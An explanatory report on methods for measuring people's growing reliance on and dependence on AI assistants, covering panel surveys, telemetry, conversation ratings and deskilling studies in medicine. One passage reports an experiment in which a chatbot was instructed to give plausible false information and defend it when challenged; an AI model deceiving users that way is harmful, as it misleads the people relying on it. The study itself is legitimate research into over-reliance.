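*Not all cognitive offloading is equal* surveyed 589 people in three waves about handing mental work to AI, and calls for new studies that account for each person's starting point. It notes that its evidence concerns how people see their own mental abilities, not how well they perform. *From "usefulness" to "dependence"* tracks changes in Chinese students' trust in AI and their view of its usefulness across four surveys in 18 months. The researchers explain that the title describes a plausible path, so the word "dependence" should not be read as a finding.

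### Testing whether a scale still means the same thing

Response shift can distort a panel too, but researchers can partly guard against this by testing statistically whether people's answers still relate to the thing being measured in the same way, a property called measurement invariance.

The test treats each answer as the result of a simple equation:

answer = starting point + weight × dependence + error

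Each statement has a starting point, which is the average answer that someone with zero dependence would give, and a weight, which is how strongly the answer responds to dependence. Researchers check whether the same statements still belong together at every wave, then whether the weights have stayed the same, and then whether the starting points have. To test the weights and starting points, they fit one version of the model in which these values can differ between waves and another in which they must be equal. If the second version fits much worse, something about the scale has changed. Researchers need both the weights and the starting points to be stable to compare averages over time.

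Suppose a questionnaire has five statements, each with a weight of 0.8, and dependence rises by 1 point. The average answer to each statement should then rise by 0.8. If four of the averages do, but the average for "I rely too much on AI" rises by only 0.2, that statement's starting point has fallen by 0.6. People may now need to rely on AI a lot more before they call it "too much". A researcher could drop that statement and use the other four.

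The test fails when the standards for all the statements shift together. If all five answers rise by only 0.2, the pattern is the same as a smaller rise in dependence would produce (0.2/0.8 = 0.25 points), so the test misses the shift. This is a serious weakness here because when everyone in an office starts using AI constantly, their idea of what is normal could easily shift for every statement at once.

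### People who leave and people who keep answering

Surveys that follow the same people lose some of them over time. The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a research institute in Tübingen, surveyed Americans about AI six times between September 2024 and July 2025. *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025) reports that the number of participants fell from 1,007 in the first wave to 514 in the last. About 55% of the women were still taking part at the end, compared with 48% of the men, and the average age had risen from 38.7 to 40.4. The share who counted as AI users stayed at about 76%. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show whether people whose reliance was changing were more likely to leave than people whose reliance was stable.

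Researchers can compare people who drop out of a study with those who stay on anything measured earlier. Suh and colleagues surveyed 114 of the 149 people who had completed an experiment a year before. The 35 who did not return had been younger and more impulsive, and 74% of them had reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47% of those who returned. The two groups had similar earlier dependence scores. But people with the same score in 2024 can change by different amounts in 2025, and nobody knows how dependence changed among the 35.

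The people who stay may change because researchers keep questioning them. Someone who reads "I rely too much on AI" every week may start to wonder whether she does. She might then report her reliance more accurately or reduce it, and either way she would no longer resemble a user who had never been surveyed. This is a particular problem for research on whether people notice a change, because the questions draw their attention to it. One way to check for this effect is to recruit new participants for the final wave. If their answers resemble those of the long-standing participants, the repeated questions probably had little effect.

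### Why one person's change is hard to measure

Even when a scale measures people fairly well at each wave, the difference between two of their scores can be mostly error. If the scores at both waves have the same reliability and the same spread, then:

reliability of the change = (reliability of each score − correlation between waves) / (1 − correlation between waves)

Reliability here is the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If scores have a reliability of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.70 between waves, the reliability of the change in scores is (0.80 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70), or about 0.33.

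This is because subtracting one wave's scores from the other's removes much of the real variance but none of the error. Suppose the scores at each wave have a variance of 1, of which 0.80 is real and 0.20 is error, and the correlation between waves is 0.70. The variance of the difference is then 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.70 = 0.60. Errors at the two waves are independent, so they contribute 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. Only the remaining 0.20, a third of the total, reflects real differences in how much people changed. An employer who used such scores to find the employees who were becoming most dependent would be choosing largely by chance.

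A panel survey can measure a group's average change more accurately than one person's change, because individual errors tend to cancel out in the average. Suppose everyone's dependence rose by exactly two points. The reliability of the change would be zero, because nobody would have changed more than anyone else, but a large panel would still show the two-point rise.

Better scales and more waves both help. The overall motivation score in Suh and colleagues' study had a reliability of 0.91, and its correlation between August 2024 and August 2025 was 0.75. If the reliability was the same both times, the formula gives a reliability of 0.64 for the change in score, so most of the differences in how much people's motivation changed were probably real. With six waves, a researcher can fit a line through all of a person's answers, so one careless answer matters less than it would when subtracting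 one score from another.

### Five weeks and fourteen months

The experiment that Suh and colleagues followed up had not found a rise in dependence. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 149 Americans into two groups, balanced by gender, mental health and earlier AI use. In one group, 89 people used an assigned assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, for at least ten minutes a day to talk about things like stress and personal struggles. The other 60 carried on as usual. Everyone answered the same five-statement dependence scale six times in five weeks.

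Reported attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points in the group with an assigned assistant, but neither group reported a measurable increase in dependence. People in the assigned group were evidently willing to report changes in their feelings about AI, so they weren't just repeating their old answers. Five weeks may have been too short for dependence to grow much, or the increase may have been too small to detect among so few people.

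The follow-up suggests that a small increase may already have begun. The table gives averages for the 114 people who answered all three surveys that Suh and colleagues compared.

| | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported dependence (5 to 20) | 6.01 | 6.33 | 6.87 |
| Motivation to use AI (1 to 4) | 2.13 | 2.36 | 2.17 |
| Positive attitudes to AI (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 3.90 | 3.65 |
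| Negative attitudes to AI (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.17 |

The first increase in dependence, of 0.32 points, was not statistically significant, but the total increase of 0.86 points over 14 months was. The 95% confidence interval for the total increase, calculated from the published figures, is roughly 0.4 to 1.3 points.

The change was small and near the bottom of the scale. Someone who disagrees with all five statements, but not strongly, scores 10. The average participant therefore still rejected the idea that they were dependent, but a little less firmly than before. By the end, scores had risen for 41% of participants and had stayed the same or fallen for the other 59%.

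The experiment itself probably didn't cause the increase. A year later, people who had been told to use an assistant scored 7.06 on average and the others 6.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Suh and colleagues point out that AI systems changed a great deal during the year and that they can't separate the effects of those changes from changes in the people. By August 2025, the participants were also answering the dependence questions for about the seventh time, and the repetition may have affected their answers. Comparing the two groups doesn't rule this out, because both had answered the questions every week.

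### What the rise means for users' reports

These results are evidence against the claim that people's answers can't reveal growing dependence at all. The average answer rose, and measuring that rise didn't require anyone to remember June 2024. If people always judged themselves by whatever had become normal, or denied being dependent, the average should have stayed flat.

But the participants may not have known that they had changed. A person can strongly disagree with a statement one year and disagree the next without realising that her answer has changed. If an interviewer had asked whether she depended on AI more than she had a year earlier, she might have said no. Suh and colleagues could find the increase because they had kept the old answers, so their result is better evidence of what researchers can learn from users than of what users know.

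The answers from the final year look more like growing reliance than growing dependence. Scores clearly rose only on the parts of the scale about using AI excessively and relying on it too much. They did not clearly rise on the parts about distress when AI is unavailable, failed attempts to cut down, or harm to the rest of a person's life.

The rise might also have come from participants becoming stricter about what counts as "too much". Suh and colleagues report no test of measurement invariance for the dependence scale, and with 114 people such a test might not have settled the matter. However, participants' negative attitudes toward AI weakened along with their positive ones. This counts against the explanation, because negative attitudes should have strengthened if participants had simply become more critical of AI.

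It is also not known whether the participants' actual dependence rose by a similar amount, because they took no tests without AI. The true increase could have been far larger than they reported, or there may have been none. The 59% whose scores did not rise are just as hard to interpret. Some may have been like the office worker, whose answers would stay the same as her dependence grew, while others' dependence may not have changed.

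### A panel in which willingness fell

Reliance doesn't have to grow with time. WRKdefined, a podcast network, summarises a ten-month, six-wave study of more than 1,000 Americans, which seems from its size and dates to be IWM's panel. People became less willing to delegate tasks to AI and to tell it things about themselves. The decline was pronounced for personal matters, but willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable. WRKdefined interprets this as calibration, meaning people learned from experience what AI was suitable for.

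The result is a reason not to assume that familiarity always increases reliance. It also makes it less likely that people in surveys report an increase just because they believe everyone uses AI more each year. However, about half of IWM's participants had left by the last wave. If enthusiasts had been more likely to leave, average willingness would have fallen even if no individual had changed. Comparing the early and late answers of the people who stayed would rule this out, though the enthusiasts who left might have changed differently.

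Willingness to delegate is also different from dependence, and even from reliance. IWM's *database api reference* lists a measure of how comfortable people feel delegating different types of task, rated from 1 to 5. A person may feel less comfortable delegating and still do it more, particularly if opening the assistant has become a habit. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, people used a chatbot for small tasks more often than other people said they would prefer to use one. In the donated chat histories that Cheng and colleagues studied, users asked AI to settle the matter in a rising share of their personal questions, although the donors were a small and unusual group. The two results could both be right, because one concerns what people say they are willing to do and the other what they typed.

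IWM's *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction* was designed to track, among other things, people's confidence in their own thinking and abilities. This confidence may be more relevant to dependence than willingness to delegate, because someone who grows less confident that she can write alone may be less willing to try, whatever she thinks of AI.

### What random assignment adds

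A panel can show that two things change together, but researchers usually need random assignment to find out whether one causes the other. Even then, they learn only about the effects of what they assigned. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* describes a four-week trial in which OpenAI and MIT randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of communicating with a chatbot and different kinds of conversation. Neither assignment had an overall effect on outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence. People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they chose how much to use it. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more.

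A trial can also miss a change if it combines measures that move in different directions. In a 2025 trial, Kirk and colleagues separately measured how much people liked an AI and how much they wanted it. A person can lose enthusiasm for an assistant and still feel drawn to it. Suh and colleagues' averages fit that possibility, since reported dependence rose while positive attitudes fell. A survey that measured only whether people liked AI would have suggested that they were becoming less dependent on it.

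### Asking about change as well as measuring it

To find out whether users know that they have changed, researchers would have to ask them and compare their answers with the change recorded across repeated surveys. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) collected both kinds of data on students' trust in Copilot, a programming assistant. The students rated their trust on six statements in three surveys. They also said, after a short period of use and again after a longer one, whether their trust had increased, decreased or stayed the same. Reports of increased trust were less common after the longer period than after the short one, and reports of decreased trust were more common. The students were evidently not just assuming that trust grows with use.

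A panel on dependence could easily do the same. Each year it would ask the office worker how many of last week's emails the assistant drafted, and in the final year it would also ask whether that number had gone up. If her yearly answers rose from 4 to 14 but she said that nothing had changed, she could report her current use but not the trend. If her answers stayed at 4 while the actual number rose to 14, she would be misreporting her current use, and asking her every year wouldn't reveal the trend.

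## Records of how people use assistants over time

If the office worker reports in every survey that the assistant drafts 4 of her 20 weekly emails when it drafts 14, a record of her work would reveal the mistake. Software can keep such a record from her first day, before anyone thinks to ask her about it. It can also capture details that hardly anyone could report, such as how many seconds she looked at a blank email before opening the assistant.

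### What telemetry can capture

Five signals seem most useful for tracking reliance. Each could also change for a harmless reason.

| Signal | Change that might mean growing reliance | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks begun with the assistant | She starts 14 of 20 emails with it, up from 4 | Her employer has built it into the email program |
| Time spent trying before asking | She asks after 5 seconds instead of 3 minutes | She has learned which emails it handles well |
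| Editing | She changes 5% of the words in a draft instead of 40% | The drafts have improved |
| Checking | She stops opening the attachment to confirm a figure | The assistant makes fewer mistakes |
| Size of the tasks handed over | She asks for a whole reply instead of a better sentence | The assistant can now write whole replies |

The time a user spends trying a task before opening the assistant is probably the best sign of habit, since it should shrink if a blank email alone is enough to make them open the assistant. Checking the assistant's drafts is the hardest behavior to record, because a user who reads a draft carefully without touching the mouse looks the same in a log as one who has left the desk.

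When a user starts editing an assistant's email drafts less, a researcher can look for the reason by counting mistakes in the emails she sends. If there are more mistakes than before, she is probably checking less carefully, and if there are fewer, the drafts have probably improved. A chat log contains only the draft, so the researcher would also need the sent emails.

Researchers' categories can also hide a change. In the report on its survey linked to usage records, Anthropic (2026) counts a session as automated if the user hands over a task with little input. One of its examples is editing an email and then making it more casual. The office worker's early requests to polish her own drafts and her later requests for whole replies could therefore both count as automated. Her automation score might stay the same as she moved from one to the other.

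All five signals measure reliance, and none of them directly shows a loss of skill.

### The offloading score in detail

The offloading score that Padmakumar and colleagues published in May 2026 is meant to distinguish small requests from large ones. A simple count of requests gives asking for a synonym the same weight as asking for a whole report. Suppose two programmers each complete a job in ten steps and use AI for one step. The first programmer's AI step replaces two steps by hand, so the job would have taken 11 steps without AI, and the score is (11 − 10)/11, or 0.09. The second programmer's AI step replaces 31 steps, so the job would have taken 40, and the score is (40 − 10)/40, or 0.75.

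To get these numbers, software compares successive screenshots to find where one activity ends and another begins. Language models describe each activity, group the activities into steps, and identify which steps involved AI. The model that generates the hypothetical unaided version of a step also receives the neighbouring steps, so that it can match their level of detail. Splitting the hypothetical work into smaller steps than the real work would inflate the score.

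Human judges rated more than 85% of a sample of imagined steps at least 3 out of 5 for plausibility, a fairly low bar. The score fell, as it should, when the researchers deleted AI-assisted steps from the recordings. It stayed about the same when they reworded the steps or used a different model to generate the alternatives.

The main test was the experiment with 40 freelance programmers. The researchers expected the group with one hour to rely on AI more than the group with four. They also collected measures other than the offloading score.

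| Measure | One hour | Four hours | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Share of steps that involved AI | 16.4% | 9.7% | 0.03 |
| Share of code written by AI | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| Mental effort, as reported by the programmers | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |

Padmakumar and colleagues emphasise that the offloading score distinguished the groups when older measures, including self-report, did not. However, the share of steps that involved AI also distinguished them, so it is unclear how much the imagined workflow adds. The self-report was also about effort, and a programmer could accurately say that the work was hard despite having handed most of it to the tool. The same survey included questions about how the programmer and the tool had divided the work, and those answers would be a fairer test of whether people can report their reliance.

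The researchers also tested how well the programmers understood the code they had submitted. Across all 40, programmers with higher offloading scores tended to understand their code slightly less well (a correlation of −0.145). The correlation strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers left out the group with moderate-to-high scores and good understanding, but leaving out people who don't fit a pattern usually makes it look stronger. A high score on its own is therefore weak evidence that someone has lost track of their work.

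The experiment recorded each programmer on a single job. Researchers could follow the office worker by recording her for one week each year. They would have to use the same language model each time to estimate what she would have done unaided, or a change in the model's estimates could look like a change in her. Even then, her score would rise if the assistant became able to do more per request. The method also requires recording everything she types, which many people would refuse to allow.

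### Behaviour that goes with missed errors

Researchers can also look for behaviour that tends to accompany bad results. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 77 people from two universities for three tasks: ranking items by their usefulness for survival, summarising a scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot gave plausible but false information, such as wrong admission prices, and had instructions to defend it if challenged. The researchers measured over-reliance by how much of this false information affected each person's final answers.

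A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses of more than three seconds. The researchers cut the logs into segments of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar ones with software. They found 154 groups and kept the 54 that also predicted over-reliance in data set aside for testing. Of these, 18 were linked to especially high or low over-reliance, and the researchers summarised those 18 as five patterns.

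| Behaviour | People who kept more errors | People who kept fewer errors |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, with little editing | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the text |
| Starting (article and trip) | No distinct pattern | Read the task carefully before using the chatbot |
| Consulting the chatbot (ranking) | Went back to its answer for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items themselves |
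| Moving around the page (article) | Scrolled broadly and pasted long passages | Clicked on particular places and edited them |
| Hesitating (ranking) | Paused, typed and deleted a question, then accepted the answer | No distinct pattern |

The last pattern is a reason not to treat a pause as a sign of independent thought, since these people seemed to have doubts but accepted the chatbot's answer anyway. However, the pattern is based on only nine people, who were questioning a chatbot instructed not to back down.

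Every segment of a person's log had the same over-reliance score, based on their final answer, so the patterns show what people who missed errors tended to do, not which action caused them to miss one. Most of the patterns also appeared in only one task. Frequent pasting may be a sign of over-reliance when someone is planning a trip but a good way to move a list of addresses into a spreadsheet. Participants had to use the chatbot, and the time limits were tight enough that they needed its help, so they may have copied more than they would at home.

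Some participants could describe what they had done. One who over-relied on the chatbot reported asking it to rank the items and then following its list. Liu and colleagues used such accounts to check their interpretations of the logs. So users may be able to report the behaviour that puts them at risk even if they don't know it has led them to accept errors.

The patterns are also about over-reliance, which is different from dependence. If the chatbot had been accurate, the people who copied most would have done well, but their results would not have shown whether they could have planned the trip themselves.

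### A million and a half conversations

AI companies have an enormous number of users' conversations, though they don't normally have recordings of users' screens. Sharma and colleagues had Claude models rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three risks: that a conversation could give the user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments with the assistant's, or lead the user to hand over to the assistant actions that should express their own values, such as breaking up with a partner.

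Severe cases of each of the three risks occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The most common, the risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076%. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily. The risks were concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate level of one of these risks, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

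The researchers rated dependence separately from these risks. In the severe cases, users asked whether to shower or eat first, worried about message limits, and returned after saying they would manage on their own. Some said they couldn't make decisions by themselves, so the ratings rely partly on self-reports that users volunteered in conversation. The office worker never tells the assistant that she needs it. She pastes in an email and asks for a reply, and a model would probably detect no dependence in that conversation.

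Privacy limits also restricted the researchers to analysing single conversations, so they did not follow individuals over time. Someone who asks the assistant to make thirty decisions in one long chat will stand out, but someone who spreads the same thirty decisions over thirty chats may not. Gradual dependence develops across conversations, so this design cannot detect it in any particular person.

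#### The rise in feedback data

To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues used a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps these for longer. Conversations with moderate or severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, but remained below 10% of the sample.

Personal topics became more common over the year, but this doesn't fully explain the increase in risks, because they also became more common within the riskiest topics. The increase began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But it continued for several months, and a change caused only by the new models should have been more sudden. Users may also have become more comfortable confiding in the assistant.

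Different people may also have been giving feedback. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 20 are risky and 500 are complaints about broken code. If a better model eliminates the complaints, 20 of the remaining 500 conversations are risky. The rate doubles from 2% to 4%, although the number of risky conversations hasn't changed.

#### Approval in the moment

Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe risks more often than to the average conversation. The same was true of conversations with signs that the user had adopted a false belief. But the thumbs-up rate was well below average when there were signs that users had acted or made judgments against their own values. These signs often included expressions of regret.

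A thumbs up is a brief self-report, and these results suggest that it is a poor way to detect harm a user hasn't recognised. A user may also approve because she knowingly wanted someone else to decide. The ratings don't show whether a user missed the harm or chose to hand over the decision, and nobody asked the same users what they thought a month later.

### How use changes with experience

Anthropic (2025) also studied its own staff, using 200,000 transcripts to compare their use of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, in February and August 2025.

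| | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty of the task (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Longest run of actions without human input | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Messages from the employee per transcript | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Transcripts that involved design or planning | 1.0% | 9.9% |

Employees were handing over harder tasks and saying less while Claude worked on them. In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, 132 engineers and researchers also reported using Claude for an average of 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. They had to recall the earlier figure, so memory errors may have distorted it. The survey also asked for their names, and people who work for an AI company may not want to seem slow to adopt its product.

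Anthropic says that the logs corroborate the survey. They match it on the direction of change, but they can't confirm the percentages, because the sampled transcripts show how the mix of tasks changed but not how much total use grew.

Some employees described a gradual change in detail. One compared it to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes, then for routes they mostly knew, and finally for the daily commute. Another said, "I am for sure atrophying in my skills as a software engineer." These employees had evidently noticed the change, although they work where colleagues constantly discuss the effects of AI.

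#### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people outside the company supervise Claude Code. By default, the user must approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

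Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. If so, a log that recorded only approvals would make experienced users look more careless than they are. But the increase in interruptions doesn't prove that they supervise carefully, because someone who approves each action has little reason to interrupt. Interruptions should therefore become more common once approvals stop, even if people pay no more attention. Only 32% of interruptions were to give Claude missing technical information or corrections, while 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

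The most experienced users are also unusual. The data covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so a person needed about five sessions a day to reach 750. Such people may have been more willing to let Claude work alone from the start.

#### Newer and longer-standing users

In a comparison published in March, Anthropic (2026) divided Claude users into those who had signed up at least six months earlier and everyone else. The longer-standing users were much less likely to hand over a task with a simple instruction and more likely to work on it with Claude in several rounds, which doesn't fit a simple story of growing reliance. They also used Claude more for work and for a slightly wider range of tasks.

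Their conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same kind of task, and 4 points after it also accounted for things like country and choice of model. Claude judged whether each conversation succeeded, so a user who had learned to write requests in a way that Claude rates highly might score well without getting better results.

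If experience helps people get more out of an assistant, it can increase their dependence even if they lose no skill, just as a better assistant can. The office worker might correctly feel that she had mastered a tool, but not notice that she now had more to lose without it.

However, people who sign up early may have been more skilled all along, and those who got little out of Claude may have left before the six months were up.

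### Separating the causes of one person's trend

Each of Anthropic's comparisons rules out some explanations and leaves others.

| Comparison | What stays roughly constant | What could still explain the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Employees in February and August 2025 | Employer and product | Better models, different tasks, new staff |
| Claude Code users with few and many sessions | Product | Heavy users being different people, changed settings, better models |
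| Newer and longer-standing Claude users in the same week | Date, and therefore the available models | Early users being different people, dissatisfied users having left |

People's tasks may have changed. In another analysis, Anthropic found that the share of sessions spent fixing faulty code fell by nearly half over seven months, while people used Claude more for running code, analysing data and writing documents. The choice of product also matters. According to Anthropic's survey report, a typical blog post takes 13 rounds of conversation in Claude's chat and Cowork products but a single request in Claude Code, so a blogger who switched to Claude Code could suddenly appear far less involved.

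Following one person removes the problem of other users leaving. Her record can then be written as a sum:

share handed over in month t = a + d·t + m(t) + k(t) + e(t)

Here a is the share of her work that she handed over at the start, and d is how much she herself changes each month. m(t) is the effect of changes in the assistant, k(t) is the effect of changes in her work, and e(t) is ordinary month-to-month variation.

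Suppose the office worker's emails are either routine or difficult, and that she gets a new role with more routine ones.

| | Share of her emails at the start | Handed over at the start | Share of her emails two years later | Handed over two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 50% | 30% | 80% | 74% |
| Difficult | 50% | 10% | 20% | 54% |
| All emails | 100% | 20% | 100% | 70% |

If nothing but her work had changed, she would now hand over 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10%, or 26%, so her new role explains 6 points of the 50-point increase. Suppose the share also jumped by 15 points in the two weeks after the company released a better model, and stayed there. A researcher might attribute this jump to the model. The remaining 29 points, spread over 24 months, make d about 1.2 points a month, an increase that would not stand out to her in any single month.

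This calculation works only because the model improved in one visible jump. If the assistant gets slightly better every week, m(t) rises steadily, as d·t does, and we can't separate the two from her record alone. People may also take months to discover what a new model can do, so some of its effect would look like personal drift. The company could test the effect of an update by randomly delaying it for some users. If those users increased their use as fast as everyone else, the update would not be the main cause of the increase.

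Even a perfect estimate of d would not show why a person was changing. She might have learned what the assistant does well, formed a habit, lost confidence, or lost the ability to write alone. Any of these could explain why Cheng and colleagues' 52 donors increasingly asked AI to make decisions.

### Missing records and mistaken labels

A company sees only what people do with its own products. If the office worker moves from ChatGPT to Claude, Claude's records make her look like a new user whose use is growing quickly, and ChatGPT's make her look like someone giving up AI, when she has only switched products. Neither company can see that she discusses difficult emails with a colleague before she asks the assistant for a reply.

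Labelling errors are a particular problem when the behaviour is rare. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but an error of one level can still turn a moderate case into a severe one. If one conversation in a thousand is truly severe, and a model flags all of these but also one in a thousand of the others, about half of the flagged conversations will be mistakes. The errors can also make a trend look smaller than it is. If severe cases double from one to two per thousand and the mistakes stay at one, the measured rate rises from two to three, an increase of only 50%.

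It can also be hard to work out how people who share their records differ from those who don't. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* compares 237 people who donated their chat histories from Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, with users who did not. Donors were more likely to be single and had lower well-being. How intensively they used chatbots is one of the most important things to know for research on dependence, but the study is inconsistent about it. Its text says that donors used chatbots more intensively, while its statistical results indicate the opposite once other differences are taken into account.

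The researchers statistically corrected for differences between donors and everyone else in age, gender, relationship status and how long they had used chatbots, but not in well-being or intensity of use. If people who are worried about their use are less willing to donate, this correction won't make up for their absence.

Samples from companies have a different bias. Only 12% of the people in Anthropic's linked survey were women, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. The results may not apply to an office worker who writes emails all day.

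### Consent and control of the data

Donors in the Character.AI study could remove sensitive passages on their own computers before uploading their chats. This is a sensible protection, but it may remove the most relevant evidence. A user who is ashamed of having asked a chatbot whether to leave her husband will probably delete that exchange first. In workplace studies, employees may not feel free to refuse a manager who asks for their logs. The emails they paste into an assistant also contain the words of colleagues and clients who never agreed to take part.

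Following people for years makes these problems worse. Two years of someone's conversations can reveal her health, finances and opinion of her boss, even though a single conversation may reveal little. The restriction that kept Sharma and colleagues from tracking individuals protects users from this scrutiny, but also prevents researchers from seeing how those users change.

Companies decide how long to keep conversations, which ones researchers may analyse, and what to publish. Anthropic has published findings unfavourable to its product, including that users gave risky conversations higher approval ratings. Sharma and colleagues also released their rating instructions, so other companies could apply them to their own users' conversations. But outsiders can't check the ratings against the original conversations, and a company that profits from frequent use has a reason not to search thoroughly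 for dependence.

People face fewer obstacles when they study their own use. The office worker could compare her old requests with her recent ones without sharing either, and she would know which emails she had rewritten and when her job had changed.

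## Tests of people without the assistant

If the office worker compared her old requests with her recent ones, she would see that she now asks for whole replies, but she couldn't tell whether she could still write them herself. No log records that half of the dependence gap, so measuring it requires testing people without the assistant.

Researchers can test how people perform without an AI assistant by having them do a set task alone and scoring the result. They can also assign people to stop using AI for days or weeks while they carry on with their lives, which shows what people do instead, such as asking a colleague. Sometimes people lose access because of an outage or a ban. Nobody can prepare for an outage or decline to take part in it, but researchers have to work with whatever records exist.

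### Doctors looking for growths

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. After that, the software was on or off depending on the date, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared these unassisted examinations with those from the three months before the software was introduced.

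Before AI was introduced, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%). The drop was 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The drop in adenoma detection may reflect a change in the patients rather than the doctors. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues still found a drop after correcting for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, expects that other differences between the patients remained. She also points out that the researchers had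 no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can affect how many adenomas they find. The centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest drops, as one would expect if those rates had been partly luck.

In the examinations with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also fewer than the 28.4% they had found alone before the software arrived. This leaves the same doubt, because the doctors might have lost skill that the software only partly replaced, or there might have been fewer adenomas to find. The study's closest measure of dependence is the difference between the two rates after the software arrived, 25.3% with it and 22.4% without. That difference of 2.9 points is small enough to be due to chance.

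*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used similar software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
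| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after losing the software than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval rules out a drop as large as the Polish estimate but not a smaller one, although the two studies counted different growths. The experienced doctors found no more growths with the software than without it, so they had little to depend on. The less experienced doctors were still learning, so improvement from ordinary practice may have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

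Both results could be right. The Polish doctors still had the software on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. If so, the Polish doctors may have kept their skill at finding adenomas but looked less carefully.

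There is little other evidence from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, takes a reassuring view of a study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection rates did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors could have improved for other reasons during the study's three years.

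Neither Budzyń and colleagues nor Pedersen and colleagues report asking the doctors whether they thought their unaided work had changed. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the Polish study and works at one of the centres, said the results were a surprise, according to Rogelberg (2025) in *Fortune*. The doctors would have had trouble noticing a drop even if they had looked for one. They averaged about 34 unaided examinations each in the later period. At the old rate, a doctor would have found adenomas in nine or ten of those patients, and at the new rate in seven or eight. Chance alone often produces a difference that big. A doctor who misses an adenoma also usually doesn't know it was there.

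### Cancer specialists who felt rusty

Some specialists did notice a change in themselves. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a year-long study of a North American hospital system that had begun using AI to draft radiation plans for cancer patients. The 42 participants included doctors, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, who work out how to aim radiation at a tumour and spare healthy tissue. Planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better.

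After a few months, however, participants began to say things like "My intuition is rusting." One dosimetrist, who normally drafted three or four plans by hand, now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan. When an interviewer asked about this, she said maybe she was skipping some of her usual tinkering. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less skilled at planning by hand.

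These people reported a gradual change in their own abilities within a year, while their assisted work was improving, which is evidence against the claim that users *cannot* report growing dependence. But Ehsan and colleagues did little to check whether the reports were accurate. They asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without AI in an informal workshop exercise. The dosimetrists took longer than they used to, but the researchers give no times, and anyone might work more slowly at a workshop. Nobody knows whether the specialists who felt rusty had lost more skill than those who felt fine.

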